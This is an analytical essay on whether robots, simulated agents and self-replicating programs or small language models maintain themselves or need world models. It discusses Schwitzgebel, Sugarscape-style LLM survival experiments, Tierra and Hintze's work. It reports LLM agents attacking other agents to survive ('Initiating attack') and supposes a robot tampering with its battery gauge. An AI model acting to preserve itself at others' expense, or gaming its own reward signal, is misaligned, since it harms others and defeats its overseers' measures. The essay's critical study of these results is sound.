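The energy in these simulations is only a number. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines a robot with physical needs. It runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When it detects a fault in its leg, it orders a replacement, scans the new part to check that it fits, and swaps it in. If one of its three processors fails, the robot can eject it and run on the other two until a new one arrives. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light coming through cracks. The robot may also have to reject fake parts that would ruin it.

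Schwitzgebel counts the robot as minimally autopoietic because it maintains itself and its boundary, uses outside energy to resist decay and, in a sense, generates its own material parts. He argues that autopoiesis is defined by organisation, so it does not require biological materials.

One objection is that the robot doesn't make its parts. Schwitzgebel replies, much as Hintze does for language models, that people also depend on nutrients they can't make. He adds that the robot could assemble a leg from three modules. But a person's cells build amino acids into proteins, including the enzymes that do the building, while the robot receives a finished processor from a factory it does nothing to maintain. This difference weakens the comparison with food. Assembling a leg from three modules is also unlike growing one, because the modules are already made.

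Another objection is that the robot doesn't depend on continuous activity. For Kiverstein and colleagues, each process in an autonomous system would break down without the others, so the system has to keep producing itself. Schwitzgebel sees no reason why replacing parts when necessary shouldn't count. He also suggests putting the robot in an acidic environment that constantly eats away its shell, so that it has to keep applying fresh lacquer. This answers the objection for the shell but not for the processors, which would survive unused for years. The electromagnets don't fully answer it either, because someone could put the fallen modules back together.

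The robot probably isn't autopoietic in Maturana and Varela's sense, but it does a good deal to maintain itself by finding its own energy and using it for repairs. It would also do badly in the scrambling test. If its internal map showed the sunny places on a different hillside, it might walk into the shade and run out of power. Self-maintenance arguments therefore apply to the robot much better than to a language model, although the need for light doesn't explain how the robot got its map. Engineers might have installed the map or trained the robot to make one.

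According to Kiverstein and colleagues, robots that physically produce themselves have proved hard to build. Some researchers instead look for patterns of sensing and movement that sustain themselves, much as a habit persists because someone keeps practising it.

Vieira and Gabora (2026), in *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, apply a similar idea to thoughts. They describe networks of representations that help to produce one another, and argue that language models already work this way to some extent, but in the service of the user's goals. They add that such a network doesn't have to predict the world accurately. For example, the claims in a conspiracy theory can support one another for years without being true.

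### Language-model agents that can starve

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, August 2025) describes an experiment that put language-model agents in a simulated world with limited energy. The world is based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. On a 30 × 30 grid, an agent uses one unit of energy to stay still, two to move and 150 to reproduce, and gains 50 when it finds food. Agents can also share energy, or kill others and take theirs.

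In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In another, an agent was instructed in its prompt to fetch treasure along a route that was either safe or crossed a poisoned area. The table gives the share of trials in which agents attacked and the share in which they carried out the treasure task. The attack figures are given with and without an extra sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game.

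| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Treasure, safe route | Treasure, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
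| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami call these results evidence of "genuine survival instincts". But every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials with the standard prompt and in one with the "game" prompt, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.08 on Fisher's exact test).

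The treasure results are also ambiguous. The prompt warned that an agent stepping on poison would "die soon", so an agent might have turned back because it expected to die before finishing the task.

Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents no explicit goal of surviving, but the prompt told them that they would die if their energy ran out and that they could "attack and kill" others. They explain the agents' behaviour by noting that human writing is full of reasoning about survival, which language models learn to imitate. This seems right, since starving characters in stories often fight over food, and one agent's message reads like a line from a science-fiction film: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

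Nothing in the simulation could have given the models a survival instinct. When an agent died, the program stopped querying the model for that agent's moves, and the weights stayed the same. In the two-agent trials, attacker and victim apparently ran on the same model, so killing the other agent did not affect which weights remained in use. The "game" prompt did not change the energy rules, so if it did reduce GPT-4o's attacks, the model was responding to the wording rather than to a need.

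The agents' ability to find food also seems to come from their earlier training. They collected two to three times as much energy when the prompt listed the coordinates of nearby objects as when it drew a map in text characters, although they needed energy just as much in both cases.

The researchers studied unrestricted reproduction only with GPT-4o-mini, because a growing population of agents raised the model fees beyond what the team could afford.

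In a later simulation, accuracy matters more directly. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charge agents energy for every token they generate:

cost = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size).

A model with 4 billion weights uses about 60 units of energy for 2,000 tokens, and one with 9 billion uses about 90. Agents gain 200, 500 or 800 units for a correct answer to an exam question and nothing for a wrong one. An agent switches off when its energy reaches zero, but another agent can revive it by donating energy.

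An agent with scrambled weights would soon run out of energy here, so these agents do depend on being right, but only about exam subjects that the researchers chose. The model's file remains available for the next run even if the agent runs out of energy. Hansen and colleagues use "survival" only as an analogy.

The agents' goals also came from the prompt. In one version, agents were told to maximise their own energy, and in another, the group's. Agents given the group goal started donating energy to revive others, which sometimes switched the donors off.

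*TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation whose agents have limited lifespans, points out that a language model's weights usually stay frozen, so lasting change has to come from the shared environment. Its agents write texts that remain after they die. A note that correctly describes where to find food could therefore help later agents survive, and they might copy it. This process would favour accurate notes to some extent, but it would not change the model's weights.

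### Computations that only some systems need

Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, proposes six basic computations that any system must perform if it has to keep itself going:

- Arouse matches effort to demand.
- Orient selects the inputs that matter most.
- Valence evaluates things as good or bad for the system.
- Position locates the system and other things in space.
- Boundary distinguishes the system from its surroundings.
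- Attune adjusts the system in response to experience.

Page argues that a thermostat has no needs of its own because it works just as well after failing to keep a room warm. The test is whether a system's continued operation depends on its own success at maintaining the necessary conditions. He doesn't assume that any current AI system meets this standard. Schwitzgebel's robot might, but the Sugarscape agents don't, since the researchers could let them survive with negative energy by changing one line of code.

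If Page is right, his theory gives no reason to think that a language model must perform these computations. He still suggests that their absence may explain several failures of current AI, such as making up facts and obeying instructions hidden in a document. He admits that engineers already have other explanations for these failures.

A further problem is that his proposed test for machines excludes from the start any system maintained by others, however well it models the world. To count as performing one of the six computations, a machine must rely on its own conditions of persistence rather than a target from outside. The network trained on taxi rides through Manhattan keeps track of its location, but it would fail this test for Position because people maintain it.

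### What a real need could add

If two copies of a network receive the same observations, rewards and interruptions during training, training changes their weights in the same way, whether the "energy" in the reward is the charge in a real battery or a number in a program. A real need therefore puts no more pressure on the network to model the world than an exactly equivalent training objective does.

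It is hard to write an objective equivalent to the need to keep a real battery charged. A real battery drains faster on steep ground, in cold weather and when a motor is worn, and designers may not anticipate all of these. A robot rewarded for a high battery reading might also learn to tamper with the gauge, which would not keep it running once the real battery ran out.

Real needs have drawbacks too. A robot that runs out of power learns nothing more until someone recharges it, while a simulated robot can fail and restart many times. A need may also require knowledge of only a small part of the world. The robot has to know about sunlight and spare parts, whereas predicting text pushes a language model to learn about rivers, medicine and medieval coins as well.

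Researchers could separate these effects by training four robots with the same body, network and number of training steps. All four would earn rewards for delivering parcels.

| Robot | Power supply | What low charge does |
|---|---|---|
| Real battery | A battery it has to recharge | The robot slows down and then stops |
| Unlimited power | A cable or regular battery changes by staff | Nothing, because the charge never runs low |
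| Simulated battery | Unlimited, but software tracks an imaginary battery | The software slows and stops the robot as a real battery would |
| Battery score | Unlimited, with the same imaginary battery | The robot loses points but carries on |

Afterwards, the researchers could use probes to test how well each network's activity predicts where the chargers are and which routes use the most energy. They could also move the chargers to see how quickly each robot adapts.

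The robot with a real battery would probably learn more about chargers than the one with unlimited power, because it can't deliver parcels with a flat battery. Both robots are rewarded only for parcels, so this difference would show that a need can add to the pressure from a given task. The results from the robot with the battery score would show how much of that effect an ordinary penalty can produce.

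Comparing the robot that has a real battery with the one that has a simulated battery would test whether a physical need adds anything beyond a simulated one. If the software copied the battery perfectly, the two robots should learn equally good models. If the robot with the real battery learned more about cold weather, that would most likely be because the designers had left the cold out of the simulation.

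## Programs and small language models that copy themselves

When a Sugarscape agent starved, the weights that produced its moves stayed the same, so its death exerted no selection on them. Some programs do pass on their own code, and those that leave more descendants become more common, but the computer they run on supplies everything else.

### Parasites in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory fills with programs that copy themselves. He treats memory as their space and processor time as their energy. A scheduler gives each program short turns on the processor. When the memory is about 80% full, a process called the reaper starts removing programs. It generally takes the oldest first, but programs that cause errors go sooner. The system also flips bits at random in stored code and in new copies.

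Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long and only copies itself. It finds its beginning, its end and its copying code by searching for short patterns that mark them.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a Tierra run. One type, only 45 instructions long, can arise when a single flipped bit turns the pattern that marks the copying code into the one that marks the end of the program. The mutant then calculates its length as 45 and copies only that much, so its offspring have no copying code. They can still reproduce if an ancestor is close enough, because Tierra lets programs run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it.

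*Buchnera* lost its genes over millions of years, while this parasite lost nearly half its code in one step. The loss helps it when the scheduler favours small programs, because it has much less to copy.

The parasite contains a little information about its surroundings, since someone who read its code could predict which pattern marks the copying code of the programs around it. This is a world model in the broad sense, although the parasite can't update it. If someone replaced that pattern throughout the ancestors, including in their own calls to it, the ancestors would copy themselves as before, but the parasites would search for a pattern that no longer existed. They would leave no offspring, and the reaper would remove them sooner because of their errors. Ray saw much the same happen when hosts became scarce. Most parasites could no longer find copying code and died, the hosts recovered,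 and the cycle began again.

So accuracy about the neighbours affects how long a parasite lasts and how many copies it leaves, but the parasite doesn't maintain itself. Random bit flips ruin any program that stays in memory long enough, and Ray's programs don't repair the damage. Their lineages last because new copies replace the old ones.

Some later programs, called hyper-parasites, did obtain extra processor time. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code changes the parasite's record of what it is copying, so the parasite's processor starts copying the hyper-parasite instead. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) calls this energy parasitism, as opposed to the informational parasitism of the 45-instruction type. But the hyper-parasites use the extra time to reproduce, not to repair themselves.

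Ray points out that processor time and memory were almost uniform in Tierra, and that programs therefore evolved largely by developing ways to exploit one another. For example, some programs with 79 instructions resisted the original parasite, but a parasite with 51 instructions could still exploit them. Neighbouring programs varied and affected copying, unlike the electricity supply.

In Avida, a similar system from 1993, researchers can also reward programs for chosen tasks, such as adding two numbers. Programs that perform these tasks get extra processor cycles, so they reproduce faster (*Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*). *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* describes Avida programs that evolved odometry, the ability to measure how far they have travelled.

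### Small language models in a box

Hintze tested whether language models can evolve in a similar way. Each model has a genome, which is a text that specifies how to train its offspring. The mistakes the model makes when reproducing this text are its mutations. His first models had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights and learned little besides their own genomes.

The models ran in a sandbox that Hintze calls the box, which had no network access and kept each model out of the others' files. The box also served as their environment, running their code and sampling their output by the same rules for every model. It did not inspect the genomes or decide what an offspring would be. Hintze compares the box to the physics and chemistry that a cell depends on. In the search that produced Thompson's tone-detecting circuit, by contrast, an outside program copied and mutated the candidates.

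Hintze followed one lineage for three generations, sampled 20 offspring in each, and found 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. The others had fatal mutations. One of them saved its model under a name the box doesn't look for, so these genomes need at least one correct piece of information about their surroundings. In a version with extra text that had no effect on training, "ever" changed to "evs." in one offspring, and all 20 of its own offspring inherited the change.

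To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier. Each model had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations, from which it paid for its own training and then one trillion for each offspring. Two mutations spread through the population:

| Model | Cost of its own training (trillions of operations) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
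|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made training use more resources, so the model produced three fewer offspring, but ten more of them were exact copies. Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%.

In another experiment, Hintze chose parents only by how fast they replicated. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. The speed score, like OpenAI's user ratings, favoured something other than what its designer needed.

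### What selection kept

Hintze then gave three lineages extra material to carry. At each step, he chose the next parent from the current parent's offspring. He selected for efficient and accurate copying in the first two lineages and for success in a simple game in the third.

| Extra material | What happened to it | What happened to copying |
|---|---|---|
| An abridged short story | It lost its title and some of its words, and shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes | The cost of a copy fell more than 20,000-fold |
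| 100 facts | 26 mutated in 300 steps, and correct answers fell from 100 to 84 | No useful mutation appeared |
| Instructions for playing the game | They became perfect at step 107 | An early mutation doubled the cost in two out of three models |

In the game, blocks fall towards an agent that has to catch small ones and avoid large ones. The agent's four sensors have a gap in the middle, so it can't always tell the two apart from a single reading. It has two bits of memory. Random instructions succeed about 47% of the time, and the best instructions that don't use the memory succeed 77.5% of the time. The lineage passed that level within eight steps and eventually reached 100%. When Hintze held the memory at a fixed value, the perfect player's score dropped to 50%.

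The memory therefore stores something about the block that the current sensor reading leaves out. This is a world model in the broad sense, and selection produced it in a lineage that never powered or repaired itself. But Hintze chose what to select for, as an animal breeder does, and catching a block didn't earn the model any computing time. The language model wasn't essential to this result, since the game-playing instructions improved about as fast when an ordinary program mutated them.

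The 100 facts were also accurate information about the world, but they didn't affect copying or the score, so when "Sport played at Wimbledon" became "Sporo played at Wimbledon", nothing selected against the mistake. Unlike a weight file that is copied exactly, Hintze's models can lose what they don't use, as *Buchnera* did.

Drift probably doesn't explain all the losses. A shorter story takes less work to copy, so selection may have favoured deletions. Hintze also followed only one lineage of each kind, which makes the speed of the losses uncertain.

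### When copying becomes exact

In another experiment, the weights themselves were the genome, and each model's own program copied them with small random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. The populations had to play the same game, but their average performance rose only from the ancestor's 50% to between 57% and 60%.

At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because mutations broke the copying program faster than selection could remove them. Ray had seen two communities in Tierra die after their genomes grew much longer while the mutation rate stayed the same.

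Twelve of Hintze's populations avoided this because, in each, a change to the copying program disabled mutation, the step that altered the weights. For 20 generations, no offspring in these populations differed from its parent. A model with this change has an advantage because its offspring inherit no new damage, but its descendants can't get any better at the game. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero to prevent this change, all 80 new populations died out.

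Ray used exact copying deliberately. When he wanted to watch programs compete without evolving, he set the mutation rate to zero. Programs of different sizes still drove one another to extinction, so selection continued among the types already present, but no new types appeared. (If there were parasites, he also had to require programs to breed true, because parasites scramble genomes even without mutation.)

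The same would apply to a language model that copied its own weight file exactly. Its copies could become very common and might displace those of another model, but natural selection couldn't lead the lineage to model anything new.

### Teaching a larger model

A large language model can't write out all its knowledge as a genome, so Hintze asked whether it could pass that knowledge on by teaching. He trained a new network on text generated by Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a model with 600 million weights, which is small by current standards.

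The child network learned to reproduce the genome almost perfectly but acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. After training on about two billion tokens, it had recovered about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on seven standard tests. The best-fitting curve levels off at 41%, although a straight line fits the results about as well. The child kept a larger share of the facts that the parent predicted most confidently.

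These losses occurred in a single generation, without selection. Hintze expects more losses in each later generation, though he measured only the first. He estimates that producing 100 better-trained child models would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card, and concludes that evolving a population of good copies this way isn't feasible at present.

### Do the models sustain themselves?

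In 1994, a NASA panel proposed defining life as a "self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Hintze drops the word "chemical" and argues that his models qualify. He responds to the objection that they aren't self-sustaining by pointing out that no organism builds itself without outside supplies. He adds that even the classic self-copying patterns in grid simulations rely on the rules of their grid.

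The panel apparently meant something else by "self-sustaining". Benner (2010), in *Q&A*, an article about synthetic life, explains that the panelists allowed life to need food, as long as it didn't depend on an intelligent being, such as a gardener or a keeper, to provide it. On this reading, something can need amino acids and still be self-sustaining, but not if it needs Hintze and his computers.

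But the panel's test seems too strict. A houseplant in a dry flat is clearly alive, even though it would die if its owner stopped watering it. The owner brings the water, but the plant uses light to make sugar, builds its own leaves and seals its own wounds. A system can maintain itself using supplies that others deliver, as long as it does this kind of work itself.

Hintze's models contribute to their own reproduction, because a parent's genome determines how its offspring train. But they do not maintain themselves, since no part of a genome obtains electricity or restores a damaged file. His reply shows that a system can evolve while depending on outside supplies, but such dependence does not determine whether the system maintains itself. A houseplant maintains itself, unlike a stored file, although both depend on outside supplies.

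Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguishes three meanings of metabolism:

1. depending on energy,
2. having one's own store of energy to power one's activities, and
3. using and budgeting energy to build and maintain one's body.

Biologists normally use "metabolism" in the third sense. Programs like Ray's have it only in the first sense, in that they vanish when someone unplugs the computer. Hintze's models have a budget of arithmetic operations, which is a little like the second, but Boden regards the energy stores of virtual creatures as simulations.

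Viruses are a better comparison for Hintze's models than people or houseplants. *Viruses in astrobiology* explains that viruses fail the self-sustaining part of NASA's definition, while some scientists still count them as living because they reproduce and evolve. *Why did some viruses evolve to be giants while others did not?* classes cells as "reproducers", since every cell grows out of an earlier one, and viruses as "replicators", which need to pass on only the information in their genomes. Hintze's models are replicators in this sense because the box builds each new model from its parent's text.

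*The essence of life* criticises NASA's definition of life for combining self-sustenance, a property of individuals, with Darwinian evolution, which only a lineage can undergo. Hintze can therefore be right about evolution without having shown self-maintenance. His lineages evolve, but no model in them does anything to keep itself going.

Evolution is enough to create pressure towards a world model. The proteins on a virus's surface fit particular molecules on its host's cells because viruses with a good fit left more copies, even though a virus outside a cell does nothing to maintain itself. But selection favours information only if it affects copying, and nothing in Tierra or the box gave a program more descendants for predicting a power cut.

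A different environment could change that. Boden describes a later project of Ray's, the Digital Reserve, in which programs moved around a network of computers searching for unused memory. A program that could predict which computers would have room might leave more copies of itself. Selection could then favour programs that model the computers themselves, even though the computers' owners still supplied all the power and repairs.
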